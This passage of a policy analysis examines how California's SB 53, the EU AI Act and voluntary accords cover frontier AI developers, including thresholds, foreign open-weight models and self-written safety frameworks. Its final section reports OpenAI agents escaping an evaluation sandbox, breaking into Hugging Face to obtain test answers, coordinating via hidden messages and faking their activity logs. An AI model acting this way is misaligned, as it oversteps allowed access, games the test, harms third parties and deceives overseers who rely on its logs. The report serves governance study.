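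SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed, had a separate threshold for modified models. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047*, a modified model would have stopped counting as a derivative of the original once the modification used 3 × 10^25 operations. The second company in the example would have passed that threshold.

Even the lower figure would miss some of the most dangerous changes. A program leader at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory told the hearing that people who download an open-weight model can quickly strip out its safeguards, and do so again after an update restores them. Removing safeguards does not require making the model more capable, so the amount of computation is a poor guide to how much the risk has changed.

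### Why legislators still use thresholds

In SB 53's findings, California's legislature said it wanted to follow the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. It acknowledged that those companies might pose catastrophic risks later and might require further legislation. In an earlier analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that the revenue test was meant to spare startups. Anthropic has likewise argued that disclosure rules should apply only to established developers of the most capable models.

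The amount of computation used in training gives a reasonable first guess at which models those are. Epoch AI finds that models trained with more computation tend to score higher on tests, and a company can estimate the amount before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model. But the guess can be wrong. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

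A fixed threshold also gets worse over time at identifying dangerous models. Epoch AI expects that any capability of the leading models will probably be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year. The dangers that led legislators to choose 10^26 may therefore soon exist in models well below it, while the law covers more and more models that are above it but no longer near the frontier.

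How much this weakens the common-rule argument depends on what the rule is for. Small developers outside the law barely change the leading labs' incentives, as in the three-developer game, so the thresholds work quite well if the rule is meant to shape those incentives. They work badly against misuse, because an attacker needs only one capable model with weak safeguards, from a developer of any size.

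### Proposals to redraw the lines

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and recommend changes, starting with a report due by January 1, 2027. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the department may go beyond computation and revenue and propose tests based on what models can do. The statute also requires the department to aim for simple definitions that developers can apply before training and outsiders can verify. These aims conflict because developers cannot run a capability test on a model that does not exist yet, and outsiders cannot verify a computing total that the company keeps secret.

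The department can only advise, so the legislature would have to pass any change. An earlier draft let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but legislators removed that power before the bill passed. The United States Studies Centre's explainer still describes it. Anthropic, which had conceded that the computing threshold might miss some powerful models, also wanted regulators to be able to update the rules as the technology changed.

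The simplest change would be to lower the computing threshold. Guru raised that possibility at the hearing, and added that one of the models involved in Anthropic's recent security incidents was not a frontier model. A threshold of 10^25 would match the EU's and would probably have covered GPT-5 and Mistral's Large 2. It would not have covered the DeepSeek model, if the estimate of 3 × 10^24 is right. To cover that model, California would have to divide its threshold by more than 30, and the law would then reach many developers that pose little danger. Keeping the revenue test would exempt the small developers, but it would also continue to exempt a well-funded lab that sells nothing.

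California could also regulate companies instead of models. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists which companies the law should cover among the choices the state faces in implementing SB 53. The state could, for example, cover any company that spends more than a set amount each year on developing AI, and apply the duties to all of that company's general-purpose models. This would cover the lab with no revenue, as well as a company like OpenAI even when its best model was comparatively small. It would also count the experiments that SB 53 leaves out.

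A spending test would still miss developers who spend little to distill or alter a powerful model. The EU's power to designate individual models suits those cases better, but the Commission can use it only after someone notices that a small developer's model is dangerous. The scientific panel may notice. If it doesn't, outside critics will have to, and they will need to choose which of many small developers to examine.

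## Developers outside the reach of California and the EU

A developer can exceed every computing and revenue threshold in a law and still fall outside the law because of where it operates. This matters most for Chinese companies, several of which release the weights of their best models.

### What ties a developer to each law

Under *Article 2* of the EU AI Act, the Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, even if the provider has no presence there. Placing a model on the market means making it available there for the first time, and the Act's recitals list direct download as one way to do so. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers from outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before placing a model on the market, which gives officials a local contact.

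The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines a frontier developer without mentioning where the company, its computers or its users have to be. Read literally, the definition covers a company in Hangzhou with no Californian customers. California's courts would probably read it more narrowly, because they presume that state statutes do not govern conduct wholly outside the state unless the legislature clearly intended it. The US Constitution also lets them hear a case against a company only if the company has enough connection with California. Having paying customers there might be enough, but releasing a file that Californians happen to download might not be.

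California could also win a case against a developer and still be unable to collect the money. The state's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, according to the office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). OpenAI could not ignore a judgment against it because its headquarters is in San Francisco. A foreign company with no office, bank account or customers in California could, because foreign courts rarely collect another government's penalties.

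### One open-weight model from China

Suppose a Chinese company with $300 million in annual revenue trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and posts its parameters on a public website. The company has no office outside China.

The model is above both computing thresholds. Its release counts as a deployment under SB 53 because the law's definition includes making a model available for others to copy or modify. The company therefore formally has the duties of a smaller frontier developer, such as publishing basic facts about the model. But its revenue is too low for the civil penalty, so California could not fine it under SB 53 even if it moved to Los Angeles. If its revenue were $600 million, the company could face fines, but California would still have to find a way to collect them.

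The company's duties in the EU are heavier. The Act exempts some open-source models from its basic duties, but the Commission's FAQ says that open-source models with systemic risk still have the additional duties. The company would have to notify the Commission while developing the model and take steps to keep it safe and secure. If it did not, the Commission could require it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). The maximum fine would be €15 million, because that is more than 3 percent of the company's revenue, which is $9 million.

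Officials may have nobody else to pursue. The Act also places duties on importers and distributors of finished AI systems, but the law firm Freshfields notes that it has no such roles for general-purpose models. If the Chinese company never appoints a representative, it commits another violation that officials cannot easily punish.

A withdrawal order would also achieve less than it would against a closed model. When a model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can shut off access for every user. The Chinese company can only delete its own download page. If 100,000 people already have the files, each copy will keep working without any contact with the company, and some people will have posted altered versions elsewhere. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, Dario Amodei has argued against open-weight models on the grounds that developers can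 no longer revoke access, update safeguards or prevent misuse after release. Anthropic sells closed models and could gain from limits on open ones, but he is right about what a developer can do after release.

The order would still have some effect, because cloud companies and European businesses would probably stop offering the model, and most ordinary customers would then stop using it. But a criminal with a copy on a private server would keep using it. The most useful duties for open-weight models are therefore those that apply before release, such as testing for dangerous capabilities, but officials can do little to make this company carry them out.

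### What Chinese developers disclose

In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority asked the companies behind DeepSeek's chatbot what personal data it collected. The companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The authority ordered them to stop processing Italians' data. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, but people could still download the model's parameters.

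A year later DeepSeek was more cooperative in a separate case, which Italy's competition authority closed after the company made binding commitments to warn users more clearly that the chatbot can produce false information. The second case suggests that a Chinese developer will make modest changes to keep offering an app in Europe, though neither case concerned catastrophic risk.

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai have all published some safety material. In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, DeepSeek rated the built-in safety of its R1 model as moderate, similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Moonshot's technical report on Kimi K2 includes results from attempts to provoke harmful answers, and Z.ai's report on GLM-4.5 includes scores on a multiple-choice safety test. Alibaba has released Qwen3Guard, a family of models that screen requests and answers for harmful content.

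These documents mostly cover what a chatbot will say to its users. An SB 53 framework must set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and explain what the company would do if a model crossed one, and these documents do neither. Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, signed the international safety commitments made in Seoul in 2024, which called for such a framework by February 2025. It had not published one by the deadline.

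Alibaba would be the easiest of the four for American officials to reach. Its shares trade in New York, it runs data centers in the United States, and its revenue is far above SB 53's threshold. By contrast, Z.ai reported 2024 revenue of about 312 million yuan ($43 million).

Chinese law regulates all four companies, but mostly to address other dangers. Measures in force since August 2023 require companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China to keep out content the state prohibits, such as calls to overthrow the socialist system. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must also carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. Since September 2025, providers have had to label AI-generated content. The 2023 measures do not apply to a company that develops a model without offering it to the public in mainland China.

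China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025) discusses loss of human control and help with making weapons, but it is non-binding guidance. A Chinese developer may therefore face more official scrutiny than an American one before launching a chatbot, without having to publish a plan for the risks that SB 53 covers.

### Leaving the European market

A developer can also respond to the EU's rules by keeping its model out of the EU. When other companies build a model into their products, its original developer remains responsible for the model unless it has explicitly excluded distribution in the EU, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Tencent, another Chinese developer, has used such an exclusion for its Hunyuan models, whose license does not apply in the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea.

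Europeans can still download the files, but a business would have no license to use them. If it built the model into a product for the EU anyway, the Commission's guidelines would treat it as the model's provider. It would have to do the documentation and safety work for a model it had not trained.

Whether it makes sense for a company to leave the European market depends mainly on how much it earns there. If compliance costs $20 million a year, a lab that makes $2 billion in profit from European subscribers will comply, while one that gives its model away and makes $1 million there has little reason to. The threat of losing the European market is therefore weakest against developers of free open-weight models, whose products are also the hardest to withdraw.

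### Agreements that companies choose to sign

Critics also need to distinguish companies that must follow a law from those that have signed a voluntary code. In February 2026 the EU's Code of Practice had 29 signatories, according to *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026), but Meta and the Chinese developers were not among them. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter and committed to showing by other means that it met the AI Act's requirements on transparency and copyright. In late July, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) still listed Meta as a nonsignatory.

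The Act still binds Meta and xAI for any model they place on the EU market, and Christoph notes that nonsignatories can expect more requests for information. Signing is a poor guide to how careful a lab is, since xAI signed the safety chapter but failed the Future of Life Institute's safety index.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on September 29, 2026, has no law behind it. It asks companies that train frontier models to set up four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

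- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behavior, and keep it from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the other three.

Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that Amodei told reporters it was only a start. In December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

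| Developer | EU AI Act | EU Code of Practice | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Bound | Signed | Signed |
| Meta | Bound | Refused | Signed |
| xAI | Bound | Signed the safety chapter only | Signed |
| Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral | Bound | Signed | Not signed |
| Chinese developers | Bound if they place a model on the EU market | Had not signed by February 2026 | Not signed |

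The accord includes some commitments that SB 53 does not require. SB 53 makes large developers disclose how far they involved outside evaluators, but it does not require them to involve any. The accord also commits Meta to an external audit, which the company had not agreed to through the EU Code.

However, if one of the six hired no auditor by the deadline, no official could fine it for breaking the accord. Critics would have to discover the breach and complain about that company by name. The accord can give them a shared standard to cite, but they would still have to choose whom to criticize.

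### A federal law could displace the state laws

The American state laws could also lose their force, because a valid federal law overrides state laws that conflict with it (preemption). SB 53 says it does not apply where federal law preempts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. California's Office of Emergency Services can also let developers follow a federal rule on incident reporting instead of the state's if the federal rule is at least as strict.

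Congress has not passed a law that overrides state AI laws. In 2025 it considered a ten-year moratorium on them but dropped it, according to CSIS. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) summarizes the Trump administration's attempts since then to act without Congress. An executive order in December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state laws.

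A state facing lawsuits may weaken its AI law before a court rules, even without a federal statute. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. Colorado's law is not one of the frontier safety laws, and the lawsuits may not have been the only reason for the change.

The leading bill in the House of Representatives is the FRONTIER Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered an earlier draft in June. The later bill would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. In November, Trahan called for a version that would set only a minimum,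 so that more protective state laws would survive. Senate negotiators have drafted a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

If Congress required safety frameworks but not audits, Illinois could keep its annual audits under a federal law that set only a minimum, but would lose them if the law also set a maximum. Outsiders would then have to check more of the companies' claims themselves. Even a minimum could cause disputes. If a state required faster incident reports than Congress did but covered fewer kinds of incident, someone would have to decide whether the state's law was more protective overall.

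A strong federal law could still fit the argument for a common rule better than the state laws do. It would apply the same rules nationwide, and the federal government can restrict imports and impose sanctions on foreign companies. According to Axios, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones, but the United States did not yet have detailed safety standards for its own models.

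### How much the uncovered developers matter

Supporters of common rules can reply that a law can help without reaching every developer. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI all have offices in California and customers in Europe. If the laws regulate those five well, an advocacy group has far fewer developers left to investigate. Rules in large markets also affect what companies do elsewhere. A developer usually trains a model once and sells it in many countries, so a safety test it runs to satisfy EU regulators can also protect users in Indonesia. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the Brussels effect.

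This reply is fairly strong as long as the uncovered developers remain behind. The best Chinese open-weight models are some months behind the best public American ones, and further behind the models that American labs keep for internal use. If the main danger comes from the leading firm, as in Fudenberg and Koh's race model, laws that bind the current leaders cover most of that danger. A developer some months behind may also account for too little of the competition to make the leaders worse off under the law, as in the three-developer game.

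The reply is weaker when the concern is misuse. Suppose a covered lab puts strong safeguards around a model that can find serious flaws in software, and eight months later an uncovered developer releases an open-weight model with the same ability. The law gives the people who fix software eight extra months to work before attackers have that ability. That may be very valuable, but it only delays the attackers.

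A stricter law could also shorten the uncovered developers' lag behind the leaders. Suppose they are eight months behind and improving at the same pace. If a law slowed the leaders to three-quarters of their current pace, the uncovered developers would gain three months on them every year and catch up in two years and eight months. They would take longer if they relied on distillation, because they would have to wait for stronger models to copy. The speed limit Amodei proposes could have this effect, but SB 53 is unlikely to slow anyone this much.

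An advocacy group also still has to choose which of the uncovered developers to criticize, and these developers are harder to influence. The laws cover the American labs, some of which answer their critics, but barely reach Chinese developers, which have much less reason to respond to a report by a group in San Francisco or London. The group might have more influence over the Western cloud companies that offer Chinese models, and could press them to test a model before hosting it, though it would then have to choose which cloud company to criticize first.

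## One law, different duties: safety plans that companies write themselves

SB 53 can impose different duties on two developers even when it clearly covers both, because each writes the safety plan it has to follow. This creates a problem for the second premise of the common-rule argument, that the rule requires laggards to do things they would not choose to do.

### How the framework duty works

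Under the statute, as reproduced in AGORA, a large frontier developer has to do five things:

1. Write a framework describing how it "approaches" each of the ten topics. It must describe the thresholds it uses for dangerous capabilities, for example, but the law does not set any threshold itself.
2. Publish the framework on its website. It may black out trade secrets and security details if it explains the kind of material it removed and why.
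3. Follow the framework, and summarize the resulting risk assessments whenever it releases a new frontier model.
4. Review the framework at least once a year. It can change the framework at any time, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.
5. Answer for failures. The attorney general can seek a penalty if the developer breaks its framework or makes a materially misleading statement about following it, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith.

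The statute sets no standard for the justification, so a developer that expects to break a promise can delete it first and explain the change up to a month later.

### Two frameworks and one release

Suppose a careful lab promises in its safety plan that, for every release, an outside evaluator will test the model for at least 14 days and the lab will run all 40 of its tests for help with biological weapons. The lab also promises not to release a model that answers more than 1 percent of a set of dangerous questions. A less careful lab writes that it will test its models as appropriate, apply the safeguards it considers sufficient and consult outside experts where useful.

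Each company then releases a model. The careful lab's evaluator had only 12 days, two of the 40 tests failed to run, and the model answered 0.5 percent of the dangerous questions. The laggard ran three tests and consulted nobody, and its model answered 20 percent of the same questions.

The careful lab has broken two of its three promises and could owe up to $2 million if a court counts the breaches separately. The laggard has probably broken none. The attorney general could argue that three tests were not "appropriate", but would have to show that the company misapplied a standard it had left to its own judgment.

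The laggard must still publish a summary of its three tests and disclose that no outsider took part, and it cannot claim to have tested the model thoroughly. But the law does not require it to run a fourth test.

The careful lab's lawyers now have a reason to replace "at least 14 days" with "adequate time". Something similar happened under the Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary safety policy that Anthropic first published in 2023. The company keeps a public log of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026), and in October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its own three-month deadline. It extended the interval to six months and concluded that its policies needed more flexibility. Longer intervals may well produce better tests, as Anthropic argued. But if the deadline had been in an SB 53 framework, the disclosure would also have been evidence of a violation.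 The penalty depends on severity, so a three-day delay would probably bring a small fine or none, but a lawsuit would still be embarrassing. Outsiders do check companies against their own wording, as in a complaint about OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex.

### Separate documents for the law

Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a framework for regulators and kept an older safety policy alongside it. Anthropic describes its Frontier Compliance Framework as its document for SB 53 and the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework for the laws in California and the EU. Its older Preparedness Framework still covers practices that go beyond legal requirements.

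Google DeepMind has kept a single document. A researcher at GovAI, which studies AI governance, welcomes this in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* and considers the other companies' separate documents unnecessary.

Separating the voluntary policy from the SB 53 framework may limit what the attorney general can enforce. A company that breaks a promise in its voluntary policy can reply that the policy is not its framework. The attorney general could answer that the statute defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk. The ban on misleading statements applies to either document, so a company could not safely lie about its voluntary policy. But it could openly abandon a promise in that policy and probably face no penalty.

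### Five companies compared

The table below compares what five companies promise. It draws on OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* and the framework that xAI (2026) put into effect on June 30. Anthropic's row describes its voluntary policy and relies on the promise to delay that Axios quoted after the February revision.

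| Company | Example of a threshold | Action promised | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI doubles the pace of progress in AI capabilities | Delay development and release as needed, while it believes it has a significant lead | Outsiders review its risk reports under certain conditions |
| OpenAI | Model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat | No release while the remaining risk is above an acceptable level | It "may" ask outside experts |
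| Google DeepMind | Model helps groups with modest resources cause severe additional harm with weapons such as biological ones | No release until an internal body accepts the remaining risk | Outside experts "as needed" |
| Meta | Model would substantially contribute to a catastrophic scenario | Develop or deploy only with tested safeguards | Outside experts "where appropriate" |
| xAI | None specified; xAI judges whether the risk is acceptable | No release if the risk is unacceptable | No general commitment |

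Anthropic's promise on outside review is the firmest. Since April, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, has had the power to request a review and must approve the reviewers. OpenAI and Google DeepMind describe dangerous capabilities in more detail than xAI does, but each company still decides for itself whether a model has them and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. An outsider could easily prove that one of these companies had skipped a promised report, but would find it much harder to prove that it had released a model with "unacceptable" risk.

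### Promises that depend on competitors

Three of the companies have also made some of their promises depend on what competitors do. Anthropic will delay a dangerous model only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". When Google DeepMind decides whether a model's risk is acceptable, it may consider whether similar models with weaker safeguards are already public, because its own release would then add less risk. Fortune (2025) reported in April that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI's previous limit was "medium risk".

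These conditions are reasonable for each company, but they weaken a law that enforces self-written promises. In the earlier two-developer game, an expected penalty above 3 made both keep the safeguard. Suppose instead that each developer promises to keep it only as long as its rival does, and the law penalizes a broken promise. If B keeps the safeguard, A still has to keep it or face the penalty. If B skips it, A can skip it too without breaking its promise, and gets 0 instead of −3. Both developers can therefore go on skipping the safeguard, however large the penalty is.

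The result is worse if B is a laggard that promised nothing. B legally skips the safeguard, and A's promise then allows A to skip it too. Google DeepMind acknowledges in its framework that some safeguards would protect society effectively only if all relevant organizations adopted similar ones. A law requiring every developer to keep the same safeguard would solve this problem, but SB 53 lets each developer choose its own.

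### Commitments that companies loosened in 2026

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February and narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a model. GovAI thought it was better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that Anthropic had broken promises that many people had relied on for important decisions. Both can be right, since an honest change can still harm people who trusted the earlier promise. In April, Anthropic clarified that it could still pause development whenever it saw fit, which is much weaker than a promise to pause.

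When Anthropic published its compliance framework, it had said SB 53 ensured that companies could not abandon such commitments "quietly". Anthropic made its own change publicly and published its reasons. But the law would also have let it make the same change to its compliance framework, as long as it published a justification.

xAI's change was less conspicuous. In the framework that xAI (2025) issued on December 30, two days before SB 53 took effect, the company set two numerical limits for releasing a model. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it had to be dishonest in fewer than half of cases on MASK, a test that checks whether a model will lie under pressure. The June framework contains neither number. xAI also dropped the section on public transparency and outside review, though that section had mostly listed things the company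 "may" do.

The June document does not explain these changes, beyond a general remark that xAI may change its approach as it learns more. SB 53 requires companies to justify material changes, but not necessarily in the framework itself. OpenAI promises to publish a log of its changes with reasons for the important ones, and Google DeepMind lists its changes at the end of its framework.

Some of the deleted limits were not worth keeping. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique of xAI's first framework, points out that MASK had almost nothing to do with the risk of catastrophe from a model with the wrong goals. The MASK limit was also lenient, because a model that lied 49 percent of the time would have passed. But anyone with access to the model and the test could have checked whether xAI met it. The limit on biology and chemistry questions was more relevant to catastrophic risk,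 though only xAI and its partners had those questions.

Meta's revision is harder to classify. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by an organization that evaluates AI models, quotes Meta's earlier promise to "stop development" if a model reached the critical risk threshold and Meta could not reduce the risk. In the 2026 version of that sentence, Meta drops those words and promises only to implement a table of measures. But Meta now counts a model as dangerous if it would "substantially contribute" to a catastrophic scenario, a lower bar than the earlier "uniquely enable", and it has added loss of control to the risks it covers. Meta's announcement, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), calls the new version "more rigorous", which seems fair overall.

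OpenAI's next change to its safety rules could make them stricter or looser. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework after one of its unreleased models breached another company's systems.

### What the EU's Code adds

The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice leaves companies less freedom. METR compares its rule on thresholds with the one in California's SB 53, which requires a developer to describe the thresholds it uses. A company that follows the Code has to define measurable tiers of risk, based on what models can do, for each systemic risk it identifies. At least one tier must be above the level the model has already reached, so the company decides in advance what would count as more dangerous.

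The laggard in the earlier example would fail this rule, because "as appropriate" is not measurable. The Code also covers how a company manages risk internally. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the Code, has sections on who is responsible for each risk, whether they have enough resources and how the company promotes a healthy attitude to risk.

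Companies still decide where to set the tiers, and some tiers are tentative. OpenAI calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory, and it has not yet defined any for harmful manipulation, such as using a model to interfere in elections. The public also sees less than officials do. OpenAI describes its governance framework as the public summary of a fuller document. xAI has signed the safety chapter, so it may have given the European Commission measurable tiers that it did not publish.

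### What an auditor can check

SB 53 does not require an audit, because that provision was removed before the bill passed. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the experts Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047 had warned that "Transparency alone is insufficient" and called for independent checks on companies' claims. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, but auditors will still compare each company with the framework that company wrote.

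How much the auditor can find out depends on the framework's wording. With the careful lab's framework, the auditor can count the days of outside testing, look for the results of all 40 biology tests and recalculate the share of dangerous questions the model answered. The laggard's framework lets the auditor check little more than whether somebody decided that three tests were appropriate. Similarly, an auditor could have checked xAI's December limits against its test results, but with the June framework, the auditor could mainly confirm that the company had made and documented a decision.

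Audits could also make vague promises more attractive. Suppose the careful lab makes 30 precise promises in its framework, releases four models a year, and has a 5 percent chance of breaking each promise at each release. It will break six promises a year on average. If outsiders notice one in ten, officials will learn of 0.6 a year, but if an auditor notices nine in ten, they will learn of 5.4. A laggard with two precise promises and the same release schedule and error rate would break only 0.4 a year.

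This is not a good reason to oppose audits, because they would reveal false claims, and an auditor might report that a promise was too vague to test. But audits would work better if the law also set some minimum content for the safety plans. Anthropic's call in June 2026 for mandatory testing goes in that direction. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, the proposal names four kinds of catastrophic risk and would require developers to publish summaries of their test results.

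### The case for letting companies write the plans

Detailed safety rules can go out of date quickly. Anthropic's first policy called for tests with enough margin to cover a sixfold increase in a model's scale. About a year later, the company conceded that it could not confidently predict such a margin with its techniques. If a legislature had copied that rule into law in 2023, every developer would have had a duty that even Anthropic could not reliably meet.

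Self-written frameworks can also help legislators write better rules later. Singer, Bateman and colleagues argue that acting too early risks locking in ineffective policies, while waiting leaves society exposed. They say SB 53 eases this problem by producing evidence about risks and safeguards. They rely on companies' expertise but also want officials to verify companies' claims. One of the writers has since joined Anthropic and an adviser on their report has joined OpenAI, though this does not make the argument wrong.

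The argument is strongest for the details of testing, where methods change every few months, and weaker for basic duties that should go out of date slowly. A legislature could require at least one measurable threshold, or a minimum period of outside testing before release, without choosing the tests.

### Whether the law moved the laggards

Supporters can also argue that requiring companies to publish anything at all improves the worst performers. But SB 53 is not the reason most of the frameworks exist. Companies began publishing them in 2023, and METR counted twelve by December 2025, including those of all five companies in the table. CSIS found that the state bills that became law were modest and mirrored what the industry already did.

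The law did lead Anthropic and OpenAI to write new compliance frameworks, but both already had safety policies. Meta and xAI are a better test of whether the law changes anything, because the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) criticized both companies' frameworks shortly before SB 53 took effect. The reviewers thought Meta set the risk threshold for requiring safeguards too high, and that xAI had not explained what it would do if a model exceeded its limits.

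Meta's new framework appeared in April 2026, three months after SB 53 took effect, and parts of it follow the statute closely. Meta promises to send the relevant authorities summaries of the risks from internal use and to give employees an anonymous reporting channel, both of which SB 53 requires. The framework also uses the statute's own words for what employees can report, a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety". Meta presented the update as a response to more capable models, which may explain the broader list of risks and the lower threshold for concern, but the law almost certainly shaped the reporting duties. Meta also promised a report on the risks of each major release and published the first with its Muse Spark model.

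The evidence from xAI is weaker. xAI (2025) published its first framework on August 20, more than a month before Newsom signed SB 53, and that framework had the same limit on dishonesty as the December version. The law therefore made an existing promise enforceable, and xAI removed that promise six months later.

The June framework is better in other ways. In December, xAI relied on its models' basic refusals to prevent cyberattacks, but it now promises dedicated tests, filters and monitoring. The new framework also covers harmful manipulation for the first time. xAI says its list of main risks comes from the EU's Code, so the more demanding European rules probably did more than SB 53 to broaden its plans. But critics who want xAI to publish numerical limits again will have to ask xAI itself, because SB 53 does not require numbers and the Code lets companies keep the details from the public.

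## Incident reporting and the OpenAI intrusion of July 2026

Companies write their own safety plans under SB 53, but the legislature defined the critical safety incidents they must report, so the reporting duty is closer to a common rule. Its first serious test came in July 2026, when AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) escaped from an OpenAI evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models and datasets. California officials decided that the law did not require OpenAI to report the break-in.

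### From the first signs to the disclosure

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had switched off safeguards that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks, and had confined the agents to an environment without direct internet access. The agents found a way out and entered Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to the test. Nobody had told them to do this. According to Mission Local, about 1,200 agents found a place where they could leave each other messages, and 700 of them joined the attack. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

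OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on August 26, gives most of these dates:

- **Late May:** An OpenAI team noticed an agent using an improvised message board, and some cases of forbidden internet access.
- **July 5:** OpenAI opened a security incident after the agents' activity caused an outage. It repaired the software and resumed testing, but the people leading the response did not realize how much the agents had been communicating.
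- **July 10 to 13:** Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems and took some private data.
- **July 16:** Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible.
- **July 19 and 20:** A security alert led OpenAI to investigate, and it connected its agents to the intrusion.
- **July 21:** OpenAI disclosed its role.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the company's public models. Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion itself. The public learned of the intrusion from Hugging Face, and OpenAI disclosed where it came from.

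### The intrusion under SB 53's four categories

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds of critical safety incident. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), an analysis from the Institute for Law & AI, concludes that three of them clearly do not apply to the OpenAI intrusion because they require actual harm.

The category for access to model weights applies only when someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's trained parameters, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury. The intrusion injured nobody, so the category does not apply, regardless of what the agents accessed.

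The agents' conduct fits the category of **harm from a catastrophic risk** well, because they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. But the statute requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Nothing published about the intrusion comes close to that, and a fall in a company's share price does not count.

OpenAI wrote that its agents had taken "dangerous actions that no human directed". Most people would call that a loss of control, but the statute again covers a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury.

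Under these three categories, an AI model could break into a hundred companies without triggering a report, as long as it injured nobody and did less than $1 billion in damage.

The category for deception of the developer requires no injury or damage, but it has three conditions. The model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, it must do so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior, and it must do so in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. In July, Arnold and Llerena found all three conditions uncertain.

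On deception, they noted that the agents might just have used every available means to solve the task, and that nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. Better evidence came on August 26, when METR and Redwood Research, another AI research organization, published an investigation that OpenAI had allowed. Mission Local reported that the two groups found agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking a log that the developer might use to monitor the agents looks like deception in the ordinary sense.

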